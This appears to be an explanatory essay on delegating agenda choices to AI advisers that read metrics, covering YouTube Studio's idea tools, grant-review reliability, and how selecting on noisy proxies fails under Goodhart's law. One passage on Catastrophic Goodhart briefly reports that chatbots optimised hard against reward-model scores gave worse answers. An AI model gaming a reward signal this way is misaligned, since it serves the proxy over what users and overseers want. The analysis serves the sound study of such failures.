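# Delegating choices about what to work on to AI systems that read metrics

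## How AI advisers that read metrics choose what people work on

An AI adviser is a system that proposes, ranks or removes options for what a person or institution should work on next. A video maker may ask one for the subject of next week's video, a laboratory head may ask for a research question, and a foundation may ask for a first sorting of its grant applications. An agenda is what a person or institution chooses to work on, as opposed to how well the work is done. Most advisers use quantities that are already recorded, such as clicks, hours watched, citations or the scores that earlier panels gave. A recorded quantity that an adviser predicts or maximises is its signal.

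People consulted figures about their work long before AI. Newspapers tracked their circulation and broadcasters tracked their ratings. But an editor reading a ratings table still has to think of the next programme, whereas an AI adviser can propose one and give reasons for it.

### The parts of the loop

An AI adviser starts with a pool of options, such as the videos a channel might make, the questions a laboratory might study, or the applications a funder has received. The funder's pool is fixed, but a video maker's or scientist's is open-ended, so their adviser has to propose options as well as judge them.

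A model, meaning a program fitted to past records, then either predicts the signal for each option or searches for the option that would raise it most. The software is usually a recommender system or a language model. A recommender system scores and ranks items that already exist, as when a video site fills a viewer's home page. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from a large amount of text to produce plausible new text in response to a request, so it can write a video idea or a research question that was on nobody's list. An adviser may combine them by having a language model write the options and using figures from the records to estimate how promising each one is.

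The model then produces a ranked list, usually a short one. A person chooses an item from the list, changes it, or rejects the whole list. The results of the chosen work join the records that the model uses to make its next list, which creates a loop. The records become lopsided because ideas that people pursue add data, such as view or citation counts, while rejected ideas add none, so the data cannot show how the rejected ideas would have done.

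### YouTube's Inspiration tab and Ask Studio

YouTube publicly documents its two AI advisers, the Inspiration tab and Ask Studio. Both are in YouTube Studio, the site where people who publish on YouTube, called creators, manage their channels and check their metrics. The Inspiration tab, a page of illustrated idea cards, became available in all markets in July 2025, according to YouTube's *Creator updates*. YouTube (2025) announced Ask Studio, a chatbot, that September and said it wanted the tool to become "a trusted companion that Creators turn to first". Ask Studio has since become available to all users of the phone app, as Hutchinson reported in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users* (2026), though YouTube withholds it from creators under 18, channels made for children and official artist channels.

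YouTube seems to be phasing out the tab. OutlierKit's *YouTube Built Its Own Outlier Finder Into Studio* (2026) reports that YouTube began "gradually deprecating" it in August 2026 and now points creators to Ask Studio. However, OutlierKit sells a competing research tool, and YouTube's help page for Ask Studio still explains how to find ideas saved in the tab. The change matters little for tracing the loop, since YouTube told Social Media Today that both tools are "grounded in your channel data".

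The owner of a woodworking channel might open YouTube's Inspiration tab with no plan. According to YouTube's help page, the tab opens with nine suggested ideas based on her channel's data, a small fraction of the videos she could make. She can type in a theme, start from one of her old videos, or press a button for nine more ideas similar to the ones on the screen.

Each idea card comes with evidence of how well the video might perform: a level of audience interest, a digest of comments, and what YouTube calls prediction signals. YouTube does not define "perform" there or say what the prediction signals forecast. On its page about the Trends tab, another part of Studio, YouTube says the audience interest scale runs from very low to very high and is based on videos from the last 28 days with more than 1,000 views a week. The card also includes a list of related videos, with their makers, view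 counts and upload dates, and an explanation of how the idea fits what the channel has already published.

YouTube shows nine unnumbered cards instead of a ranked list, so the creator compares the evidence on each and does the final ranking herself. If she picks one, the tab drafts an outline, a title and a thumbnail, the small picture that advertises a video. She can also pick an idea with low audience interest. YouTube advises creators to treat low interest as a chance to introduce a new topic, and to "Trust your instincts and pursue ideas that feel right to you".

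After a creator publishes a video, how long viewers watch and what they comment become part of the channel data behind the next set of ideas. YouTube's product page *You bring the magic, we bring the tools* includes a sample request that asks the chatbot Ask Studio for five video ideas based on the channel's most successful topics of the past six months. If a creator makes videos from those ideas and repeats the request six months later, the new ideas will be based partly on how those videos performed.

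YouTube also collects a smaller amount of data from creators' use of the tools. It uses the prompts and ratings creators enter in the Inspiration tab to improve the product, but says it does not train the underlying generative models on them. Under Ask Studio's broader terms, YouTube uses creators' feedback to develop its products, services and "machine-learning technologies".

Ask Studio mainly uses a channel's comments, analytics and past content performance, according to Search Engine Journal. It also uses public information from across YouTube, according to the site's help page. The chatbot suggests ideas, titles and thumbnails, and comments on scripts and unpublished videos. Its comments on unpublished videos draw on general good practice and retention data, which shows how long earlier viewers kept watching.

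YouTube says the tool never has access to another channel's private data, and that it gives a more general answer or declines when it lacks the context for a question. The comments and analytics it uses come from people who found the channel, so they contain little information about people who never did. Its interest level is based on videos with more than 1,000 weekly views, so there is little data on subjects that hardly anyone has filmed. YouTube partly makes up for this with what it calls content gaps, which are searches for which viewers find no good result, but these appear only where people already know what to type. The tool also lacks the creator's own reasons for making a video unless she writes them into the chat, and YouTube deletes conversations after 30 days.

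### The same loop in three settings

AI advisers on content strategy, or what to publish, use engagement as their signal, meaning recorded audience behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies. Advisers on research agendas commonly use citations, the number of later papers that refer to a work. Advisers on grant triage, the first sorting that decides which applications get full review, use the scores or decisions of past panels.

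Feedback arrives at very different speeds in the three cases. Creators can see a video's audience within days and can learn from a bad suggestion by the end of the month. Citations take years to gather. A panel's score arrives quickly, but it reflects what the reviewers thought of the proposal. Whether the project was worth the money may become clear a decade later or never.

### Four degrees of delegation

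How much a person hands over varies as much as the signal does. Four degrees cover most arrangements.

| Degree | What the adviser does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Supplies figures about past work or about an audience | Thinks of the options and chooses among them |
| Ranks | Proposes options or puts them in order | Chooses, with every other option still open |
| Removes options | Takes some options out before anyone compares the rest | Chooses among those that remain |
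| Decides | Selects the work, which then goes ahead | Sets the terms beforehand and can stop the work afterwards |

Studio's older charts only inform creators, who supply the ideas themselves. YouTube's *Tips to learn what viewers are watching* suggests that creators look for patterns in the other videos their audience watches and consider topics from there. Begeek's *YouTube Studio* (2026) describes the September 2026 updates as a move from a dashboard to the beginnings of a copilot, which in these terms is a move from informing towards ranking.

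Research, a tool YouTube began testing in the summer of 2026, is a plain example of ranking. Net Influencer's *YouTube Tests Redesigned Studio Analytics With AI Insight Cards* relays a description of it by Mario Joos, a strategist who has worked with some of the site's largest channels. The tool lists other channels' videos, each with an "outlier multiplier" that appears to compare the video's first seven days with the rest of its channel's output, though Joos was unsure how YouTube calculates it. OutlierKit, which has its own version of the measure, gave a score of 84.8 to a video with 565,000 views on a channel of 34,600 subscribers, which implies that the channel's usual video gets fewer than 7,000 views. A creator can sort the list by this score. She can also turn on a filter that leaves only videos her existing viewers already watch. The tool is then removing options as well as ranking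 them, but she has chosen this and can undo it.

The removal is harder to undo in grant triage, where a model screens out weak applications before full review, as at the la Caixa Foundation in Spain. The last degree, deciding, covers research agents that write their own research questions and then investigate them.

In practice, these advisers differ in what a person must do to disagree with them. If the adviser informs, she has nothing to overrule. If it ranks the options, she only has to pass over the top one. If it removes an option, she must find out that the option existed before she can restore it, which takes a record of removals and somebody to read it. If it decides, she has to notice the choice and step in while there is still time to change it.

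How much people delegate in practice may also differ from how much they delegate formally. In its guide to the *Ask Studio* chatbot, YouTube assures creators that they are always in control, and no setting forces them to follow a suggestion. But a creator who makes whatever is first on the list every week has let the software decide. Counting how often a creator departs from the suggestions, and how often she considers something that was never on the list, shows how much she delegates in practice.

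### Choosing the work and doing it

The same chatbot can help creators choose what to make and present what they have already made. YouTube's guide recommends, among other requests, asking it for three ideas for the next video based on the comments on an earlier one, and asking it for a catchy title for an existing video.

The distinction between doing work and choosing it matters because evidence about the first accumulates faster. YouTube lets creators test up to three titles and thumbnails against each other on a single video, and by September 2025 they had used the thumbnail test more than 15 million times. Such a test can identify the best title and thumbnail for a video, but not whether the creator should have made a different video, because there is no other video to compare. Research has the same imbalance, since much of the evidence about AI in science concerns tasks that somebody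 had already chosen, such as predicting the shape of a given protein, writing the code for a planned analysis, or proving a theorem that a mathematician had posed. Success at these tasks is good evidence that AI speeds up research, but weak evidence of how well it judges what to research.

The two jobs affect each other. A tool that makes one kind of work much easier gives people a reason to choose more of it, even if the tool doesn't advise them.

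### When the signal and the value come apart

The woodworker may care whether her viewers learn to cut a good joint. Studio doesn't record that, so watch time stands in for it. A signal used this way, in place of something people care about but cannot measure directly, is called a proxy. Whether a number is a proxy depends on the goal, so for a creator who wants only watch time, it isn't one.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to track its goal less well once people use it to select or reward. Long viewing times may be a fair sign of an absorbing lesson as long as nobody uses them to choose topics. Once creators do, they also select videos that hold viewers by other means, such as not showing the finished table until the last minute. The same number of minutes is then weaker evidence of what anyone learned.

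In publishing, this drift takes the form of engagement capture, in which output comes to follow engagement where doing so departs from what the makers or the audience would value on reflection. A channel that drops a dull series because viewers were bored is not an example of this, because it is listening to its audience.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of what many people collectively choose to work on. Nobody can detect it by watching one channel or laboratory, because each may be trying things that are new to it while all of them converge on the same few subjects. OutlierKit, which sells a rival to the Research tool, predicted a similar effect from that tool, reasoning that two channels with similar viewers would get nearly the same list. It inferred this from the tool's design, before the general release.

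Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words or data. An experienced editor may rightly turn down a story that looks strong on every metric, yet be unable to give a rule that would have led to the same decision. Such knowledge is part of taste, the ability to tell which work is worth doing before its results are known. An AI adviser trained on records of past choices and their results can learn taste only to the extent that those records reflect it.

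## How reliable are the human choices an adviser would replace?

Supporters of delegating rely more on doubts about the people who choose now than on the taste of AI advisers. They argue that human selection is slow and expensive, that qualified people disagree about the same proposal, and that committees avoid risk. If they are right, an adviser with obvious faults might still improve on the current system, or do about as well for much less money.

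UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for British public research funding, distributes more than £8 billion a year. Over seven years, its applications rose by more than 80% while the number of grants it made halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The success rate therefore fell to less than a third of its earlier level, and reviewers spent a growing share of their time on proposals that would be rejected. UKRI responded by opening up data on up to 2,000 proposals to find out whether generative AI could reduce the workload.

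Most of the evidence on consistency comes from grant review, because funders ask several people to score the same proposal and keep the scores. Researchers have compared news editors with an algorithm, but two editors seldom score the same story idea independently, so there is little evidence of how much they would agree.

### How far grant reviewers agree

In *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (2020), Jerrim and de Vries analysed 4,144 proposals to the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's largest funder of social science, and their 15,047 reviews. Reviewers graded each proposal from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The correlation between two reviewers' grades for the same proposal was about 0.2, where 0 means the grades are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Only 17% of the variation in grades was between proposals, and the other 83% was between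 reviewers of the same proposal.

Under these conditions, a single reviewer can greatly affect whether a proposal is funded. Among proposals with four reviews, 56% of those with four strong grades won funding, compared with 22% of those with three strong grades and a weak one. Because a proposal that gets a weak review may be a weaker proposal, Jerrim and de Vries also looked at reviewers nominated by applicants. These reviewers almost always approve. Proposals with two strong independent reviews won funding 54% of the time when the third review was a strong one from a nominated reviewer, and 27% of the time when it was a weak one from an independent reviewer. This comparison probably still overstates the role of luck, because a weak independent review gives some information about a proposal's quality, while a nominated reviewer's praise gives very little.

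Other funders' records give similar correlations. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between reviewers of 2,267 recent British applications. The best language model tested reached 0.19 with individual reviewers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and put the reliability of a single review between 0.18 and 0.29. But reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants agreed closely, even before they met to discuss the proposals, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*.

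In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review procedure of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the quality of the applications, either in the scores or in the written critiques.

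All 25 applications had won NIH funding at the first or second attempt, so the reviewers were trying to rank proposals that were already good. When proposals are similar in quality, the correlation between reviewers' scores drops however carefully they read. The result therefore doesn't prove that grant review is a lottery, though people often cite it as proof. Across all NIH applications, including weak ones, the reliability of a single review is about 0.34. Gallo and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the poorer cases but only 33–35% of the best ones. Part of that gap arises because the fundable band on their scale was narrow. Still, human reviewers seem to be much better at spotting weak proposals than at choosing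 among strong ones, so an adviser would find it harder to outperform them at spotting weak ones.

Discussion doesn't clearly make reviewers' judgments more reliable. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement in the same experiment in their slides *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before the panels met, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but -0.05 between them, because each panel had reached its own shared view.

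Most disagreement between reviewers comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general tendency to be harsh or lenient would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. Training or recalibrating reviewers is therefore unlikely to remove much of it.

### What a dependable score costs

A funder can make its scores more dependable by asking more people. The Spearman–Brown formula, an old result from psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average of k reviews when r is the correlation between any two of them:

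reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A share r of the variation in single scores comes from what reviewers see in common, and the remaining 1 − r is particular to the reviewer or the day. Averaging k scores leaves the common part unchanged and divides the rest by k, as long as the reviewers' errors are independent. The common part then makes up r / (r + (1 − r)/k) of the variation in the average, which is the same formula rearranged. This share is also the expected correlation between that average and the average from a second group of k reviewers scoring the same proposals.

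With r = 0.2, as at the ESRC, the formula gives these values:

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.75 |

The ESRC's actual scores were slightly less reliable than this, at 0.44 for four reviewers and 0.48 for five. Researchers commonly call a reliability of 0.75 "good", and a funder whose reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2 needs twelve reviewers to reach it. Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the Norwegian funders would need between eight and fourteen reviewers, but they used between three and five on average.

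Proposals that are close in quality need even more reviewers. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) drew on an experiment in which 412 scientists re-reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 people reviewing each. Three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2 for overall impact, and it took twelve to reach 0.5. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.08 between two single reviewers. All of the projects eventually won funding, although half of the proposals were earlier versions that NIH had turned down.

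Getting twelve reviews for each of the ESRC's 4,144 proposals would have required almost 50,000 reviews instead of 15,000. The council typically approaches about five people to get three usable reviews, so it would have had to approach about twenty people per proposal. Later reviews also improve reliability less. Going from one reviewer to three adds 0.23, while going from ten to twelve adds 0.04. Even four reviews per application, the ideal number in an NIH simulation, would be hard for the agency to staff, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*.

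Good human judgement of this kind is therefore scarce, and an adviser might help by saving it for the cases that need it. Suppose a model could safely remove the weakest 40% of the ESRC's proposals before review. The same 15,000 reviews would then provide six per remaining proposal instead of 3.6, and the formula would put reliability at 0.60 instead of 0.48. The actual gain would be smaller, because the remaining proposals would be more alike and r would fall. It would also depend entirely on the model not removing good proposals.

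### Whether reviewers mark down new ideas

Reviewers are also accused of conservatism, a separate charge from inconsistency and one that adding more reviewers would not resolve. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested it in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly gave each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 proposals, with all names hidden, which produced 2,130 scores. A librarian assigned subject keywords to each proposal, and the researchers measured novelty as the fraction of possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

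Scores rose with novelty at first, since a proposal has to offer something new, and then dropped for the most novel fifth. The drop was large enough to make the overall relationship negative. (Experts also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, by about a point out of ten, apparently because they could see more of the flaws.)

The novelty result is less secure than the rest of the experiment. Nobody can assign novelty at random, so Boudreau and colleagues relied on statistical controls and on the 689 scores that had the necessary data. They could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse bets on average. If the evaluators were biased, though, averaging their scores would not remove the bias. A shared dislike of unfamiliar ideas would even raise the panel's reliability as estimated by the Spearman–Brown formula, because shared bias counts as agreement.

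However, a study of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals, found that journals were more likely to accept the more novel ones, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). In an earlier version of the study, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, the most novel fifth had an advantage of 18.5 percentage points over the least novel fifth at the leading journal. But journal editors see finished work, while grant reviewers have to guess whether an idea will work. Misha Teplitskiy, one of the researchers, acknowledged that novel ideas may fare worse at earlier stages.

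An adviser that relies on short-term citation counts wouldn't necessarily choose bolder work than a cautious human panel, because those counts can also be biased against novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers are less likely to be among the most cited when citations are counted over only a few years, and that they tend to appear in journals with lower citation averages.

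### Simple formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before AI advisers existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* defined the two methods being compared. In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed rule, such as an equation that adds up weighted test results, turns the same facts into a prediction.

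Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 comparisons and found that mechanical prediction was almost always as good as human judgement or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that it was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest it had no substantial lead, but when the two methods perform equally well, the one that costs less is still preferable.

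The formula's advantage seems to come from how it combines information. People are good at collecting relevant facts but less good at weighing them the same way each time. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise in their 2021 book *Noise*. Some judges are harsher than others, some react oddly to particular kinds of case, and the same judge may decide differently on another day. A fixed equation always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A language model does not always do so, and Thelwall and colleagues averaged up to ten scores from the same model for each proposal.

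The finding may not carry over well to choosing new work. Grove and colleagues reviewed predictions about human health and behaviour, where researchers could check both methods against what happened. Funders rarely can, because rejected proposals leave no results to check. Great successes are also rare and slow to show. According to Social Science Space, moderately novel papers stand out in citation counts only after nine years or more. Even a known result is weak evidence about the original choice. As Thelwall and colleagues point out, a sensible vaccine project may fail because of an unforeseeable side effect.

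Builders can get around the shortage by training a model to predict something plentiful, such as panel scores. A model that learns from thousands of reviewers may usefully smooth out their individual quirks, but it will also learn whatever they have in common, including any distaste for novelty.

None of this shows that experts do well where formulas lack data. Fang and colleagues found in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) that NIH panel scores are poor predictors of funded projects' later productivity. Boudreau and colleagues cite research in which experts working outside familiar areas do worse than naive statistical models. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) assume in their economic model that human judgement is indispensable where data are sparse, but they do not test this. Meehl's result is a fair reason to try simple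 rules on routine sorting, where similar cases come up often. There is no comparable evidence favouring either experts or formulas for picking the one strange project that will matter in fifteen years.

### What disagreement is worth

Defenders of human review reply that not all disagreement is error. An economist and an anthropologist may grade the same proposal differently because they care about different things, and both may have a point. The Norwegian data offer some support for this. Reviewers the funders had picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than average, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to disagree less. Perhaps the specialists noticed real questions that generalists missed.

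This is a good reason to have several reviewers, but a weaker reason to have only three. If three other reviewers would have accepted the application, the applicant was still rejected by chance, however thoughtful the reviewers were.

Consistency is also a poor goal on its own. Reviewers in the study by Forscher and colleagues agreed more on the quality of the investigator than on any other criterion, possibly because anyone can count past grants and publications. An adviser that only counted them would be perfectly consistent but could still choose badly.

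The better argument for keeping many human judges is that they make different mistakes. One reviewer misreads the method, another is biased against the theory, and averaging ten reviewers' scores partly cancels these errors. Averaging ten answers from one model reduces its random error but not any consistent bias, so it repeats the same mistake on every similar proposal. An applicant whom one panel has misjudged can apply to another funder and be reviewed by different people, but if both funders use the same AI adviser, it may make the same error again.

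## Choosing the signal the adviser will read

The mistakes an AI adviser repeats depend largely on the signal it reads. Nobody can measure in advance how much a project will matter in fifteen years, so people have to choose among proxies. A proxy that tracks value well across a whole pool of projects can still be a poor guide to value among the top-ranked ones, which are the ones an adviser shows.

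### Why the best-looking options disappoint

Suppose every proposal a foundation receives has a true value V, which nobody can see, and a signal P, which the adviser reads. Put both on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1. Assume that both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the correlation between them is ρ. The signal is then part value and part error:

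P = ρV + √(1 − ρ²) × error

A proposal with a very high signal usually has both a good value and a favourable error, but the foundation sees only the total. On average, the value behind a given signal is

E[V | P] = ρP

The left side is the average value of all proposals with signal P. Under these assumptions, it is a straight line in P whose slope is the covariance of V and P divided by the variance of P, which here is ρ. With ρ = 0.5, proposals that score 2 are worth 1 on average.

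If the foundation picks the top 1% of proposals by signal, its picks average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in signal but only 1.33 in value. Ranking by value would have given an average value of 2.67. Only about 13% of the picks are among the best 1% by value, and about one in fifteen is worse than the average proposal.

| Share picked | Mean signal | Mean value if ρ = 0.2 | Mean value if ρ = 0.5 | Mean value if ρ = 0.8 |
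|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 1.33 | 2.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 2.69 |

Using a better signal can help more than choosing a much shorter list. Picking the top 10% with a signal of ρ = 0.8 gives a higher mean value than picking the top 1% with a signal of ρ = 0.5.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, and illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The remedy is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate from evidence, which here means multiplying each signal by its ρ. If ρ is the same for every option, the ranking stays the same, though the foundation gets a more realistic estimate of each option's value. The ranking can change when some signals are more reliable than others. A video topic with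 a signal of 2.5 from three old videos, at ρ = 0.4, has an expected value of 1.0. A topic with a signal of 1.8 from three hundred videos, at ρ = 0.7, has an expected value of 1.26, so it should come first.

### When harder selection stops paying

In every column of the table, selecting harder raises the mean value, if only slightly, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that, under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5. A huge signal therefore tends to combine a fairly high value with a fairly high error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common, a single enormous error can produce a huge signal by itself.

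Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what follows from this. They write the signal as V + X, where X is the error, and select every option whose signal is at least t. If X is heavy-tailed, V has a sufficiently lighter tail, and the two are independent, then as t grows

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

The picks then end up no better on average than the whole pool. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, their average value instead keeps rising as t grows.

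Choosing topics by citations can help at first and then stop helping as the selection gets stricter. Consider a made-up pool of 10,000 research topics in which citations measure value perfectly for all but ten. Those ten are average in value but score ten standard deviations too high, perhaps because each is tied to software that thousands of unrelated papers cite. Choosing the top 1,000 topics gives a mean value of 1.74, and choosing the top 100 gives 2.43. Choosing the top ten selects only the ten mismeasured topics and gives 0, the pool average. The correlation between citations and value across the pool is still 0.95, so a high overall correlation does not guarantee that the top-ranked topics are valuable.

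*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Kwa and colleagues' result is of the weak kind. Even the weak form is a problem for the foundation, which ends up with average proposals after paying for the search and believes they are the best.

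It is uncertain how often real agendas meet the proof's conditions. If a few projects are worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, value may have a heavier tail than error, and extreme signals would then mostly reflect real value. The proof also makes the strong assumption that error is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. Their paper is mainly about training chatbots with reward models, programs that score their answers. The scores they sampled looked mostly light-tailed, but earlier experiments had found that optimising hard for such scores made answers worse. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the value.

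One of their examples shows how this can happen with light-tailed errors that average zero. In it, the signal is exact for very good and very bad options and noisy only for those within one standard deviation of the average, so the highest signals come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the mean value of the picks falls to the average of the pool. Their formula seems to give a limit of one standard deviation above that average, but in either case selecting harder does not lead to picking the excellent options.

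A foundation can protect itself by capping the signal, so that everything above, say, the 99th percentile counts as equal and people choose among those options on other grounds. But a cap also hides real differences at the top. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program with clipped rewards, which has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

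*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between signal and goal. The examples below apply the four kinds to choosing what to work on.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on the signal also selects for error | A laboratory pursues the question whose pilot study gave the most striking result, which was partly luck |
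| Extremal | The picks lie outside the range in which the signal was a good guide | Among ordinary applicants, those with more papers run better projects, so the adviser picks someone who signs 200 papers a year |
| Causal | The chooser changes the signal, or something connected to it, without changing the goal to match | A foundation notices that its best projects had many partner institutions, and tells weaker projects to add some |
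| Adversarial | Other people with their own aims respond to the signal | Applicants learn which subjects the adviser scores highly and relabel their old work to fit |

Regressional failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, but it is fairly predictable. Extremal failure is harder to foresee. It is a particular danger when the adviser writes its own options, because a language model searching for the idea with the highest predicted signal can produce ideas unlike any in the records used to make the prediction.

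Causal failure can happen even when everyone understands the signal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which can slow the wind enough to spoil the measurements that justified building them. Similarly, a neglected research topic stops being neglected once an adviser has recommended it to enough laboratories.

Adversarial failure is close to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell: the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more pressure people put on it and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant also retell a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

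The four kinds often occur together but need different treatments. Shrinking the signal by ρ corrects for luck, but not for applicants who have learned to write for the adviser. A funder needs audits or a signal that is harder to influence to deal with those applicants. To find out whether partner institutions improve a project, the foundation would have to add them to some projects at random and compare the results.

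### How a modest bias removes new topics

So far the errors have affected all kinds of work equally. Suppose instead that 20% of the topics in a pool are new, and that they are as good as the familiar ones but their signal is one standard deviation too low. The adviser picks the top 5% by signal.

If c is the cutoff and Q(c) is the share of a normal distribution above c, familiar topics pass with probability Q(c). New topics need an extra standard deviation and pass with probability Q(c + 1). The cutoff must satisfy

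0.8 × Q(c) + 0.2 × Q(c + 1) = 0.05

which gives c ≈ 1.55. About 6.1% of familiar topics pass, but only 0.55% of new ones. In a pool of 1,000 topics, the adviser makes 50 picks, and on average one of them is new, where an unbiased signal would have picked ten. New topics therefore fall from 20% of the pool to about 2% of the picks.

Selecting less strictly helps only somewhat. New topics make up about 1% of the picks when the adviser takes the top 1%, about 4% when it takes the top 20%, and about 8% when it takes the top half.

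The mean value of the picks is only about 3% lower than with an unbiased signal, because plenty of good familiar topics can replace the new ones. Someone who checked only the average quality of the adviser's picks, without counting the new topics, would probably not notice that nearly all of them had gone.

If the foundation knew the size of the bias, it could add one standard deviation to every new topic's signal. Bayesian shrinkage won't correct the bias, and it can make new topics rarer still among the adviser's picks, because they usually have less data behind them. Suppose there were no bias, and ρ were 0.5 for familiar topics and 0.25 for new ones. To reach an expected value of 0.8, a familiar topic would need a signal of 1.6 and a new topic would need 3.2. About 5.5% of familiar topics would meet that requirement, compared with fewer than 0.1% of new ones. The adviser is right that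 each new topic is less certain, but if it always picks by expected value, it may never gather the data that would reduce the uncertainty.

### Comparing citations, awards and expert ratings

Early citation counts are plausibly a real example of a signal that is too low for new work, though nobody has shown that the shortfall is as large as one standard deviation. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed 661,643 papers published in 2001. They scored a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs with little in common. Most papers (89%) made no new pair. They called a paper "highly novel" if its score was in the top 1% of its subject category.

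One highly novel paper reported that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts directly on an enzyme that helps keep genes switched off. Its references formed 861 pairs of journals, nine of them new. The paper became one of the most cited in its field and led to many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than comparable non-novel papers of reaching the most cited 1% in their field. They were at a disadvantage in early citation counts but had an advantage from the fourth year. They also had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least cited tenth. Nearly all of their advantage came from citations from other fields, by which they had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited. They had no significant advantage in citations from their own field. An adviser that reads two years of citations from an applicant's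 own field would therefore miss most of the advantage of such papers.

Journal prestige has the same bias. Highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (roughly the average number of recent citations per article) was 17% lower than for comparable papers.

However, *The myth of delayed recognition*, published in The Scientist, reports that few papers go from years of neglect to high citation counts. It draws on 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 and uses a stricter test, counting only papers that were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen. Both findings can be true, since early citations may predict later ones fairly well for most papers but poorly for the few that join distant subjects. Neither study can show whether citations track usefulness, because both judged early citations against later ones.

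Past awards are immediately available and hard to fake, but they record what earlier panels thought of earlier work. Early winners also go on to win more, partly because they are more likely to apply again. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect. Thijs Bol, who studied the growing gap between early winners and the rest, asks in the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018) whether funders should treat earlier funding as a sign of merit at all. He suggests that they encourage near-winners to apply again. An adviser trained on past awards would tend to discourage near-winners from reapplying, because its records show both them and hopeless applicants only as people without a grant.

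Of the three signals, only expert ratings concern the proposed work itself, but they are noisy. A score's correlation with true value (ρ) cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The ESRC's averages of four reviews have a reliability of 0.44, so their ρ is at most 0.66, and lower if the reviewers share a bias.

| Signal | Delay | Ease of gaming | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early citations | Two or three years after publication | Fairly easy, since authors can cite themselves and their friends or split one result into several papers | Novel work, and work that people use without citing |
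| Past awards | None, but the judgements may be years old | Hard to fake | Newcomers, near-winners and people changing subject |
| Expert ratings | Weeks or months | Harder, though applicants can write to please reviewers or nominate friendly ones | Very novel work, and whatever the reviewers' field undervalues |

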